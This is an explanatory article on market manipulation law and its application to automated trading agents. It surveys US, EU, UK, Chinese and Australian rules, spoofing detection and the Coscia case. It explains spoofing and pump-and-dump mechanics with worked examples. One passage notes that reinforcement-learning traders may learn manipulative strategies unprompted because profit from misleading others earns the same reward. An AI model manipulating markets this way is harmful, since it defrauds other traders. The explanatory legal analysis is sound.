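# Market manipulation law and automated agents that trade and post

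## Orders, posts and the software that produces them

Market manipulation is conduct that gives a market a false signal about the price, supply, demand or value of something traded there. Most countries forbid it, though each statute defines it in its own words. A manipulator can send the signal through orders to buy or sell, statements about the asset, or both.

For most of the history of these laws, a person chose each order and wrote each statement, but software now does much of both. An automated agent is software that chooses and carries out actions such as placing orders or publishing posts. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and whose accounts it uses, and its developer is whoever built the agent or the model inside it. In law, "agent" has long meant a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal. "Legal agent" is the safer term for that role, because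 an automated agent may not be one.

### The limit order book

Most exchanges run on a limit order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the book, where other traders can see it. A small book for an imaginary share might look like this:

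| Price | Shares that buyers bid for | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 600 |
| $10.03 | | 300 |
| $10.02 | | 400 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
| $9.99 | 500 | |
| $9.98 | 400 | |

A buyer who wants 500 shares immediately takes the 400 at $10.02 and another 100 at $10.03, which leaves $10.03 as the lowest offer. Orders at the best price usually trade first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest usually goes first. A sender can cancel a waiting order at any time, usually without a fee. Market makers, the dealers who quote prices for both buying and selling, cancel and reprice all day as news and other orders arrive, so most orders on a modern exchange are cancelled before they trade.

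Traders react to orders because an order commits money. Anyone who bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99 may end up owning them, so others infer that the bidder thinks the share is worth at least that much. Market makers also watch orders because they lose money if they sell at $10.02 to a buyer who knows more than they do and the price then rises. A common summary of the order book is its imbalance, (B − A) / (B + A), where B is the number of shares that buyers bid for and A is the number that sellers offer. In the table, B is 1,200 and A is 1,300, which gives −0.04, close to even. One new bid for 5,000 shares raises the figure to about 0.65. Many trading programs treat a figure like that as a forecast of a rising price and, within a fraction of a second, raise their bids or withdraw their offers, which can move the price before any shares trade.

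### False orders, false statements, and buying before promoting

Spoofing exploits that reaction. It means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them. Suppose a trader owns 300 of these shares and could sell them now for $10.00 each. The trader offers them at $10.03, then bids for 5,000 more at $9.99, behind 800 shares that would have to trade first. Sellers at $10.02 pull their offers to ask for more, buyers hurry, the 300 shares sell at $10.03, and the trader cancels the big bid. The gain is three cents a share, or $9. Spoofing therefore pays only in large sizes or with thousands of repetitions, which suits software. Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at different prices. The buyers who paid $10.03 lose most directly, because the price soon slips back. Market makers who moved their quotes lose too, and if spoofing is common, honest traders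 learn to distrust the order book and show less of what they want to trade.

A false statement can manipulate the market from outside the order book. For example, someone might announce a takeover that nobody has proposed, or report that a drug trial failed when it succeeded. False good news harms people who buy at the inflated price, while false bad news harms holders who sell too cheaply and often the company as well.

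In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, raises its price with false or exaggerated claims, and sells. A promoter who buys 100,000 shares at 50 cents and sells them at an average of $2 makes $150,000, and that money comes from the people who bought late and still hold the shares when the promotion stops. Small companies and obscure crypto tokens are the usual targets, since few orders stand in their books and a little buying moves the price a long way. (Lawyers also argue about open-market manipulation, in which someone moves a price through real trades alone, with no false statement and no order meant for cancellation.)

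All of these practices resemble lawful ones. Market makers cancel millions of orders, investors praise shares they own, and people sell after a price rise. Often the lawful and unlawful versions differ only in what someone meant or knew, so it is important to find out how much of the conduct a person chose.

### Three kinds of trading software

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides trading software into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic), based more on how much of the decision process each one automates than on how clever the model is. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An et al., 2026) contrasts programs that execute fixed strategies with systems that set intermediate goals and adapt. For a manipulation case, the useful distinction is between what the operator decided and what the software decided, which gives three kinds of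 software.

A rule-based program follows written instructions, such as buying 100 shares if the price falls 2 percent, or cancelling an order that has not traded after ten seconds. The operator, or a programmer working for the operator, chooses the strategy, the prices, the sizes and the conditions for cancelling. The software only checks whether the conditions are met. If the rules amount to spoofing, the code is a written record that someone planned it.

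Reinforcement learning removes that record. The method trains software by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, such as trading profit. Aldridge and colleagues give the standard objective, together with a reward that is typical in trading:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right],\qquad R_t=\frac{r_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *π* is the policy, a rule that turns the current state of the market into an action. *R* is the reward at each step *t*, equal to the return *r* divided by the volatility *σ*, so a 1 percent gain earns 0.5 when volatility is 2 percent and 0.25 when it is 4 percent. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy until the expected total is as high as the method can get it.

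The operator of a trading system trained by reinforcement learning chooses the reward, the market data or simulator used for training, and the actions the software can take, including any cap on order size, but the software develops the strategy itself. Unless the operator adds a penalty, the software receives the same reward for profit from misleading other traders as for profit from a good forecast. Researchers have run experiments to see whether programs trained this way find manipulative strategies unprompted. The finished policy is typically a large set of numbers, so an investigator will not find a line of code that tells the software to place a bid and cancel it.

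The most recent kind is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers connect the model to tools and run it in a loop in which it generates reasoning about the next step, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. One design that Aldridge and colleagues describe processes facts (prices, indicators, news) separately from opinion (investor sentiment, social media mood). A trading component combines the two, and another component reviews the results and adjusts the weight given to each next time, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

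The operator of a language-model agent sets its goal in ordinary words and decides which accounts and tools it may use, how much money it controls, and whether a person approves each action. How much the software decides depends on how the goal is worded. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American retail broker, gives sample instructions. One tells the agent to buy $100 of a given stock whenever it drops 2 percent in a day, which is a fixed rule. Another tells the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, so the software picks the stocks. If the operator also connects a social media account, the software can choose what to write about those stocks and when to publish it.

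The three kinds mix in practice. A language-model agent can write a rule-based program and then run it, so the program follows fixed rules that no person wrote.

### Agents in retail accounts

Language-model agents with trading access reached ordinary customers in 2026. On May 27, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect an outside agent to a dedicated account, at first for shares only. By September 29, Robinhood (2026) reported, over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is a little under 200 daily uses per account, but the figure does not measure trading because looking up a price also counts as a use. In the same announcement, the company said agents built into its own app were "coming soon". These agents need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch that requirement off.

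Interactive Brokers, a larger international broker, has a similar product. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reported the launch on October 22. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a customer must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one. The agent may then trade without approval in a separate partition that holds only the cash the customer moves there. In the partition, the company bars short selling, borrowing and penny stocks, which are the classic target of pump-and-dump schemes. The agent may still place limit orders, which can be used for spoofing, but the broker restricts how quickly it can submit them. In the Canadian edition of *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the company promises that an agent's instructions never become orders until the client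 submits them.

In April, Gong had judged "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, in which agents act as supervised co-pilots and constrained execution modules. The partitions and product limits fit that forecast. The option to stop approving trades fits it less well, because the customer may then supervise only by reading notifications after trades are made.

Both brokers' tools let agents read and trade, but not post. However, they connect agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside services, and an operator can still give the same agent a social media account. Posts can also reach trading agents. Robinhood has announced an $8-a-month add-on that tracks emerging narratives in social chatter across thousands of US stocks. A false post could therefore lead an agent to buy a stock without anyone considering the purchase or the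 agent's owner seeing the post.

### The parties to a case and the authorities that bring it

A single order may involve several parties. An operator gives an agent a goal. One developer built the model, and another may have built the software around it. A broker accepts the order and sends it either to an exchange, which runs the order book and monitors it for abuse, or to a dealer, which fills the order itself. If the agent also posts, a social platform publishes what it writes.

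Brokers have tried to assign responsibility by contract. Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for their agents' trades and that "all investment decisions are yours". It also says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents. Yet its launch statement promises that, if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what it did. If so, the broker holds some of the best evidence in any later case. The contract divides losses between broker and customer, but it does not bind a regulator. A customer's agreement to take responsibility for an agent's trades also does not prove that the customer intended them.

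| Authority | Reach | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US securities | Civil suits and administrative cases |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | US futures and other derivatives; manipulation of commodities | Civil suits and administrative cases |
| Department of Justice | Federal crimes in any US market | Criminal prosecution |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under SEC oversight | US brokerage firms and their staff | Fines, suspensions and bars |
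| National authorities in the EU, such as BaFin in Germany | Markets in their own country, under common EU rules | Administrative sanctions; referral to prosecutors |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | UK markets | Fines and bans; it can also prosecute |
| China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) | Chinese securities and futures | Fines and market bans; referral to the police |

FINRA has power over the broker that took the orders, but not over a private customer who runs an agent. The CFTC has begun to consider agents themselves. Its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

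How much the authority has to prove depends on the kind of proceeding. In an administrative case, the agency brings charges before its own tribunal or decision-makers, and a court can later review the decision. In a civil case, the agency sues in court for money or an order to stop, and investors who lost money can often sue as well. In the United States, both kinds of case require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury in federal court when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, which makes the agency's in-house tribunal much less useful in these cases. The FCA applies a similar standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. In EU countries, the standard for administrative sanctions depends partly on national law.

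Criminal cases can end in prison, and the prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. In the United States, the jury must also be unanimous. Chinese criminal procedure likewise requires evidence that excludes reasonable doubt. The same trades can lead to an SEC suit and a prosecution at the same time, with different outcomes. Evidence that an operator probably knew what the agent was doing may be enough for the SEC to win its suit but far too little for the Department of Justice to win a conviction.

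Much of manipulation law depends on what a person intended. Does that law apply to orders and posts produced by an automated agent that nobody told to deceive anyone? If so, whose intent counts?

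## Which law applies and what it forbids

Whether anyone's intent matters depends first on which rule applies, which a lawyer determines from the asset, then the conduct, then the enforcer. Suppose an agent buys 50,000 shares in a small US company, posts that a rival is about to take the company over, and sells when the post pushes the price up. Shares are securities, so the US securities statutes apply. Several of their prohibitions overlap here because the agent both traded and posted. Investors can sue under some of them to recover their losses, the SEC can enforce all of them, and prosecutors can also bring charges under separate fraud statutes. If the agent had traded oil futures, a different statute would apply, and if it had traded bitcoin, some of the prohibitions would not apply.

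Operators can rarely escape these laws by moving abroad. The EU's rules cover conduct anywhere in the world if it involves an instrument that trades on an EU venue. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court limited the main US antifraud provision to trades in securities listed on US exchanges and trades in other securities made in the United States. The provision still applies to a foreign operator whose agent trades New York-listed shares.

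### Securities in the United States

One of the oldest prohibitions, Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to trading itself. It forbids a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or depresses its price, "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. That purpose makes the transactions unlawful even when the trades are real.

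Section 9(a)(4) covers statements, but only those of a broker, a dealer or someone else who is buying or selling the security, or offering to. The statement must be false or misleading about a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. The person must make it to induce trading, and must have known or "had reasonable ground to believe" that it was false or misleading. The "reasonable ground" wording helps the SEC, since grounds for a belief are easier to prove than the belief itself. Investors have a harder time, because section 9(f) lets them sue only a person who "willfully participates" in the violation, and only if they traded at a price it affected and sue within one year of discovering the facts and three years of the violation. None of section 9(a) applies to exempted securities such as Treasury bonds.

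Most cases rest on section 10(b), which forbids using any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security if doing so breaks an SEC rule. The SEC supplied such a rule in Rule 10b-5 (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). Clause (a) of the rule bans schemes to defraud, clause (b) bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading, and clause (c) bans any act or course of business that operates as a fraud on anyone. Orders fall under (a) and (c), and false posts fall mainly under (b), even if the person who posts never trades. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, and in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC must prove it too.

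In *Aaron*, the Court also interpreted Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which resembles Rule 10b-5 but covers only the offer or sale of securities. Clause (1), on schemes to defraud, requires scienter, but negligence is enough for clause (2), on obtaining money or property through an untrue statement, and clause (3), on practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser. An operator who sells into a rally that the agent's false posts created could therefore be liable for mere carelessness, provided the other elements are met. The section fits a pump-and-dump much better than a scheme to spread false bad news and buy at a lower price, because the manipulator in the second case is buying. Most courts allow only the SEC and prosecutors, not investors, to bring cases under it.

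Section 17(b) requires anyone who publishes a description of a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. Even an accurate post can violate it, and its text contains no mental state requirement.

King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* lists the general provisions that enforcers use against spoofing in securities markets: sections 9(a)(2), 10(b) and 17(a), and Rule 10b-5. None of them mentions spoofing. FINRA can also use its own Rules 2020 and 5210 against brokerage firms.

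### Futures, swaps and commodities

The Commodity Exchange Act governs derivatives and also forbids manipulating the price of the underlying commodities. Its section numbers are easy to confuse because lawyers cite the original ones, but the U.S. Code renumbers them. Section 6(c) of the Act is section 9 of Title 7, and section 9 of the Act is section 13 of Title 7.

Congress specifically banned spoofing in section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which it added through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The text, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The price does not have to move, and nobody has to lose money. A violation depends mostly on the intent to cancel. In civil cases, the CFTC must show some degree of intent beyond recklessness, according to King & Spalding. The ban covers only trading on, or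 subject to the rules of, a "registered entity" such as a futures exchange.

Section 6(c)(1) is the futures counterpart of section 10(b), with much the same wording about manipulative and deceptive devices. It applies to swaps, futures and any contract of sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, including ordinary spot sales. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 implements it and covers schemes, misleading statements and fraudulent practices that a person carries out "intentionally or recklessly", whether or not they change a price. The rule also covers false reports about crop or market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price, if the person knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the report was false.

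Section 6(c)(3), with Rule 180.2, is the older kind of prohibition, which forbids manipulating a price or trying to. Courts and the CFTC have long required four elements for completed manipulation: the defendant could influence the price, an artificial price existed, the defendant caused it, and the defendant specifically intended it. For an attempt, the CFTC must prove the intent and some act to further it. The CFTC won very few contested cases on the four elements, which is a large part of why Congress gave it section 6(c)(1) in 2010.

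Under section 9(a)(2), manipulating a commodity's price, attempting to do so, or knowingly spreading false market reports is a felony punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a $1,000,000 fine. The section also cross-references the spoofing ban, making a knowing violation of it a felony. It does not cross-reference section 6(c)(1), but section 9(a)(5) makes it a felony to willfully violate any other provision of the Act or any CFTC rule. A defendant who proves they did not know about a CFTC rule cannot be imprisoned for breaking it.

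### The prosecutors' fraud statutes

The Department of Justice can also charge willful violations of the securities acts, but it often prefers two general statutes. One is wire fraud, section 1343 of Title 18, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretenses and an interstate electronic communication that furthers the scheme. Nearly every online order or post meets the communication requirement. The type of asset doesn't matter, so prosecutors can use the statute even when lawyers disagree about how to classify a crypto token.

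Section 1348 is narrower but carries a longer maximum sentence, 25 years rather than the usual 20. It covers schemes to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretenses, in connection with commodity futures and options or the securities of companies that report to the SEC. It does not require an electronic communication. Both statutes require proof of intent to defraud.

### The European Union's effects-based rule

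The US provisions mostly start with what a person meant or knew, while the EU's Market Abuse Regulation starts with what the conduct did or was likely to do. Article 12 of the regulation defines market manipulation, and Article 15 forbids both manipulation and attempts at it.

Article 12(1)(a) covers a transaction, an order or any other behavior that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It also covers behavior that secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The definition does not mention the trader's intent. The conduct falls outside the definition if the trader establishes both that the reasons for it were legitimate and that it conformed with a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted few such practices.

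Article 12(1)(b) covers conduct that affects the price, or is likely to, and employs "a fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance". It is hard to imagine deception without someone who means to deceive, so this provision comes closer to requiring intent, though it does not do so expressly.

Article 12(1)(c) covers spreading information, including rumors, through the media, the internet or any other means. It applies if the information has the same kinds of effect as under (a) and the person who spread it knew, or "ought to have known", that it was false or misleading. An honest but careless post can therefore be manipulation. Article 12(1)(d) applies the same knowledge test to false inputs for a benchmark, such as a reference interest rate, and also covers any other behavior that manipulates the benchmark's calculation.

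Article 12(2) then gives examples that count as manipulation. Some are old practices, such as securing a dominant position over supply or demand so as to fix prices, or trading at the open or close in a way that misleads investors who act on those prices. One was written with software in mind. It covers placing, changing or cancelling orders by any means, including "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies", when this has an effect described in 12(1)(a) or (b) and does one of the following:

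- disrupts or delays the venue's trading system
- makes genuine orders harder for others to identify, for instance by overloading the order book
- creates a misleading signal, in particular through orders that start or worsen a trend

In each case, a likely effect is enough. Another example covers a person who takes a position, voices an opinion about the instrument in traditional or electronic media, and profits from the resulting price move without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The opinion can be sincere and correct, so an agent that buys a share, praises it on social media and then sells it could fit this example without having written anything false.

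Suppose a trading system learned on its own to place large bids and cancel them. The CFTC would have to show that when the bids were placed, someone intended them to be cancelled. A European regulator would only have to show that the operator placed the bids and that they gave, or were likely to give, a misleading signal. That is much less to prove, and most of the evidence is in the order records.

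The difference narrows in criminal law. The EU's companion 2014 directive on criminal sanctions requires the member states it binds to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally", with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Orders that manipulate the market without intent can still justify a fine, but the directive requires the possibility of prison only when there is intent. National law can go further.

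### How British courts read the rule

The UK kept the regulation as UK MAR when it left the EU. The two leading judgments concern its predecessor, section 118(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. That section covered orders that gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price.

Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, had traders in many countries who layered orders in London-listed shares in 2007 and early 2008. They did this by ordering contracts for difference, which pay out the change in a share's price without delivering the share, from dealers who hedged by automatically placing matching orders on the London Stock Exchange. Swift Trade argued that its own orders lay outside the statute. The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument in 2013 and upheld a fine of £8 million, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the firm's appeal later that year. The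 firm was responsible even though an automatic step separated its traders from the order book. But that step was entirely predictable and the traders relied on it, so the case is weaker authority where an operator could not foresee what its software would do next.

*FCA v Da Vinci Invest* (2015) concerned three traders who layered orders in 186 shares during 2010 and 2011. Mr Justice Snowden treated the test for market abuse as objective. It depended on the impression the orders gave or were likely to give, and the FCA did not have to prove a particular state of mind. The court also attributed the traders' conduct to the company whose accounts they used. It imposed penalties totalling £7.57 million on the traders and firms.

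A trader's motive could still matter to the defense, even though the FCA did not have to prove it. Section 118(5) excepted orders placed for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice. Under the regulator's code, a purpose of inducing others to trade was a sign that the reasons were not legitimate. British prosecutors, by contrast, must prove a mental state under the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to mislead the market by statements or conduct, with a maximum prison sentence of 10 years.

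### China and Australia

Article 56 of China's Securities Law forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false or misleading information that disrupts the securities market. Either act is enough, and the article specifies no mental state. Article 181 of the Criminal Law is narrower because it applies only to a person who both fabricates false information and spreads it, with serious consequences. The CSRC can therefore fine someone who only passes on another person's fabrication, but that conduct falls outside the wording of the crime. Article 55 of the Securities Law lists frequent or large orders placed and cancelled "not for the purpose" of trading. This is close to the American definition of spoofing, although the article as a whole covers conduct that affects price or volume as well as conduct intended to affect them.

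Australia's Corporations Act goes further toward a pure effects test. Section 1041A forbids taking part in transactions that create or maintain an artificial price, or are likely to. (Orders that never trade fit better under section 1041B, which covers false appearances of trading and also has an effects limb.) But in *Director of Public Prosecutions v JM* (2013), the High Court held that a price is artificial when it results from a transaction whose sole or dominant purpose was to set or maintain the price at a particular level. An Australian regulator that bases its case against an operator on an effect may therefore still have to argue about why someone traded.

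### Crypto-assets

The EU closed most of its gap by adopting the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Its manipulation rules have applied since December 30, 2024. Article 91 repeats the main prohibitions in Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, including those on misleading orders, deceptive devices, spreading information that a person knew or should have known was false, and publishing opinions without disclosing a conflict of interest. It covers crypto-assets that trade on a platform in the EU, or whose issuer or promoter has applied for them to trade on one, even when the conduct happens outside the EU. A token that is itself a financial instrument, such as a digital share, remains under the Market Abuse Regulation.

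In the United States, which law applies still depends on the type of token. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) divides crypto-assets into five categories. Digital commodities (including bitcoin, ether and Dogecoin), digital collectibles (which generally include meme coins) and digital tools are not securities in themselves. Digital securities are securities, and whether a stablecoin is one depends on its features. A seller can still turn the sale of a non-security token into a securities transaction by promising work that buyers reasonably expect to bring them profits.

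Whether a crypto-asset is a security or a commodity affects which manipulation laws apply. A false post about a meme coin will usually fall outside sections 9, 10(b) and 17. That leaves wire fraud and, if the coin is a commodity, section 6(c)(1) with Rule 180.1. The SEC and CFTC wrote that almost any non-security crypto-asset "could" be a commodity. Spoofing on a spot crypto exchange is harder to classify because the dedicated spoofing ban does not apply if the exchange is not a registered entity. In that case, the CFTC must prove a deceptive device instead.

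Congress has so far failed to draw clearer lines. The Clarity Act would split oversight between the two agencies and give the CFTC the larger share, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). On September 15, 2026, 49 senators voted to open debate on the bill, 11 fewer than it needed. The Senate never voted separately on its manipulation rules, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The bill expires on January 3, 2027. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) judged it unlikely to pass by then and thought a Democratic revision in the next Congress more probable.

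The CFTC is meanwhile trying to do more with its existing powers. On October 5 it proposed a new category of trading venue for exchanges that let retail customers trade crypto with borrowed money. Exchanges could opt in and would then need controls against manipulation (Lang and Shakil, 2026, *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*). Only Congress can give the agency general oversight of spot crypto markets.

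### The rules side by side

The US civil maximums in the table are per violation, at 2025 levels. "SEC penalty" means about $236,000 for a person or $1.18 million for a firm, or the gain if larger. "CFTC penalty" means about $206,000, or $1.49 million for manipulation, or triple the gain if larger. Courts can also order defendants to give up their profits. DOJ is the Department of Justice, and ASIC is Australia's securities regulator.

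| Rule | Conduct | Mental state | Enforcer | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | Trades that move a price or create activity | Purpose of inducing others to trade | SEC, DOJ, investors | SEC penalty; 20 years |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(4) | False statements by someone who is trading | Purpose of inducing trades, plus knowledge or reasonable ground to believe | SEC, DOJ, investors | SEC penalty; 20 years |
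| Exchange Act 10(b), Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Scienter | SEC, DOJ, investors | SEC penalty; 20 years |
| Securities Act 17(a) | Fraud in the offer or sale of securities | Scienter for (1); negligence for (2) and (3) | SEC, DOJ | SEC penalty; 5 years |
| Securities Act 17(b) | Undisclosed paid promotion | None named | SEC, DOJ | SEC penalty; 5 years |
| Commodity Exchange Act 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing on a registered entity | Intent to cancel | CFTC, DOJ | CFTC penalty; 10 years |
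| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(1), Rule 180.1 | Deceptive devices and false reports | Intent or recklessness | CFTC, DOJ | CFTC penalty; 10 years |
| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(3), Rule 180.2 | Price manipulation or an attempt | Specific intent | CFTC | CFTC penalty |
| Commodity Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | Price manipulation, false reports, listed violations | Specific intent or knowledge | DOJ; CFTC for civil penalties | $1,000,000 and 10 years |
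| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Scheme to obtain money or property | Intent to defraud | DOJ | 20 years; 30 if it affects a bank |
| Securities and commodities fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1348 | Scheme involving listed assets | Intent to defraud | DOJ | 25 years |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation 12 and 15 | Misleading orders, devices or information | None named for orders; knew or ought to have known for information | National authorities | At least €5 million for a person; €15 million or 15% of turnover for a firm |
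| EU criminal directive | Serious manipulation | Intent | National prosecutors | National maximum of at least 4 years |
| MiCA 91 | The same conduct in crypto-assets | As under the Market Abuse Regulation | National authorities | As under the Market Abuse Regulation |
| UK MAR 12 and 15 | As in the EU | As in the EU | FCA | Unlimited fine |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012 | Misleading statements or impressions | Knowledge, recklessness or intent, by offense | FCA and other prosecutors | 10 years |
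| China Securities Law 55 | Manipulation, including cancelled orders | Varies by type | CSRC | Ten times the gain, or 10 million yuan if the gain is small |
| China Securities Law 56 | Fabricating or spreading false information | None named | CSRC | Ten times the gain, or 2 million yuan if the gain is small |
| Australia Corporations Act 1041A | Transactions that create an artificial price | None named in the section; fault elements for crime | ASIC, federal prosecutors | Civil penalty; 15 years |

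## When orders count as manipulation

The American spoofing ban depends on what a trader intended to do with an order when placing it. Exchange records show the order's size, when it arrived and left, and whether it traded, but not the trader's intent. A high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing, because honest market makers also cancel nearly all their orders. Investigators therefore compare the orders a trader seems to have wanted to fill with those the same trader placed on the other side of the book at the same moment.

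### Reading intent from fill rates

For example, a share might have a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.02. A trader who wants to buy 1,000 shares cheaply bids $9.97 for them, then offers 20,000 shares at $10.03. Other traders see the large offer and lower their bids, and someone in a hurry to sell lets the trader have 1,000 shares at $9.97. The trader cancels the large offer, and the price recovers. The trader then does the reverse, offering the 1,000 shares at $10.05 and bidding for 20,000 at $9.99. The price rises, a buyer pays $10.05, and the trader cancels the large bid.

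| Order | Shares shown | Shares traded | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bid at $9.97 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Large offer at $10.03 | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Small offer at $10.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Large bid at $9.99 | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |

The gain is 1,000 × ($10.05 − $9.97), or $80. Someone who bought at the first offer and sold at the first bid would have lost $20.

The spoofer cancelled 40,000 of the 42,000 shares shown, or 95.2 percent. A market maker has the same cancellation rate if it posts a quote for 1,000 shares 21 times, cancels it 20 times as the price moves and trades once. But the market maker's bids and offers are about the same size and fill about equally often, while the spoofer's small orders always trade and the large ones never do.

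How the trader displays the orders is another clue. An investor who really wants to sell 20,000 shares usually tries to hide the full amount, because showing it drives the price down before the shares are sold. Many exchanges therefore offer iceberg orders, which display only a small part of the full quantity. Spoofers tend to display the order they don't want filled and hide the one they want to trade.

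The large orders carry a risk. If a buyer had taken the whole offer at $10.03, the trader would have sold 19,000 more shares than they owned, even after the cheap purchase, and would have lost $190 for each further cent the price rose. That $190 is more than twice what the round earned, so a spoofer has good reason to cancel quickly.

One round like this proves little, since anyone can change their mind. It is much harder to believe that a trader changed their mind 500 times, always just after the small order filled.

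### The CFTC's guidance

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) interprets Congress's 2010 ban on spoofing as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so reckless, negligent or accidental trading is not spoofing. An operator who runs a trading program without checking how it cancels orders may be reckless, but that alone would not violate the ban. The CFTC would have to bring a case under Rule 180.1, for which recklessness is enough.

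The Commodity Markets Council wanted the ban to cover only traders who meant to mislead others and exploit the deception. BG Americas, an energy company, wanted to exempt any order that was at risk of trading, however briefly, which would have made every order in the example above lawful. The CFTC adopted neither proposal. It requires only intent to cancel, not intent to manipulate, and it does not exempt an order just because part of it traded.

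The agency protected cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to trade. The futures and securities industry associations had given the example of a trader who enters a larger order than necessary, to be sure of covering a hedge, and cancels the rest once the hedge is complete. The agency looks at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and the fill rates to distinguish such cases from spoofing, but it set no numerical threshold. It also said that a single order can violate the ban if the trader had the required intent, though in practice a case built on one order would need strong evidence of that intent from another source, such as a message.

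### Coscia and the decoy program

The best evidence of intent in the early cases came from software. Michael Coscia, who ran Panther Energy Trading, was the first trader convicted under the ban, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). His appeal led to the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the leading decision.

In 2011 Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two trading programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. The programs placed a small order on one side of a futures market and large orders on the other, waited for the price to move, and cancelled the large orders once the small one had filled. Then they did the same in the other direction. The whole process took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large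 orders and made $1.4 million.

Park testified for the government, whereas Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer in a later case, was charged. Park said Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park understood as getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also said the programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when the small orders had filled completely, or when any part of a large order had filled. The last condition is the most damaging, because someone who wants to sell 20,000 shares does not withdraw the offer when the first 100 have sold.

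The trading data fitted the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. The average order he showed to the market was about 16 times the size of his average fill, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders.

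Coscia argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague because "spoofing" had no settled meaning in the trade and the statute's definition could cover ordinary tools such as fill-or-kill orders, which cancel themselves unless they trade immediately and in full. The Seventh Circuit answered that the statute's definition gave enough notice by itself. It distinguished fill-or-kill orders, which are meant to trade and cancel only if a later event prevents that, from Coscia's large orders, which he had designed not to trade. The judges also thought that the need to prove intent kept prosecutors from charging people arbitrarily, and that Coscia could not challenge the ban as vague in other people's cases because it clearly covered his own conduct.

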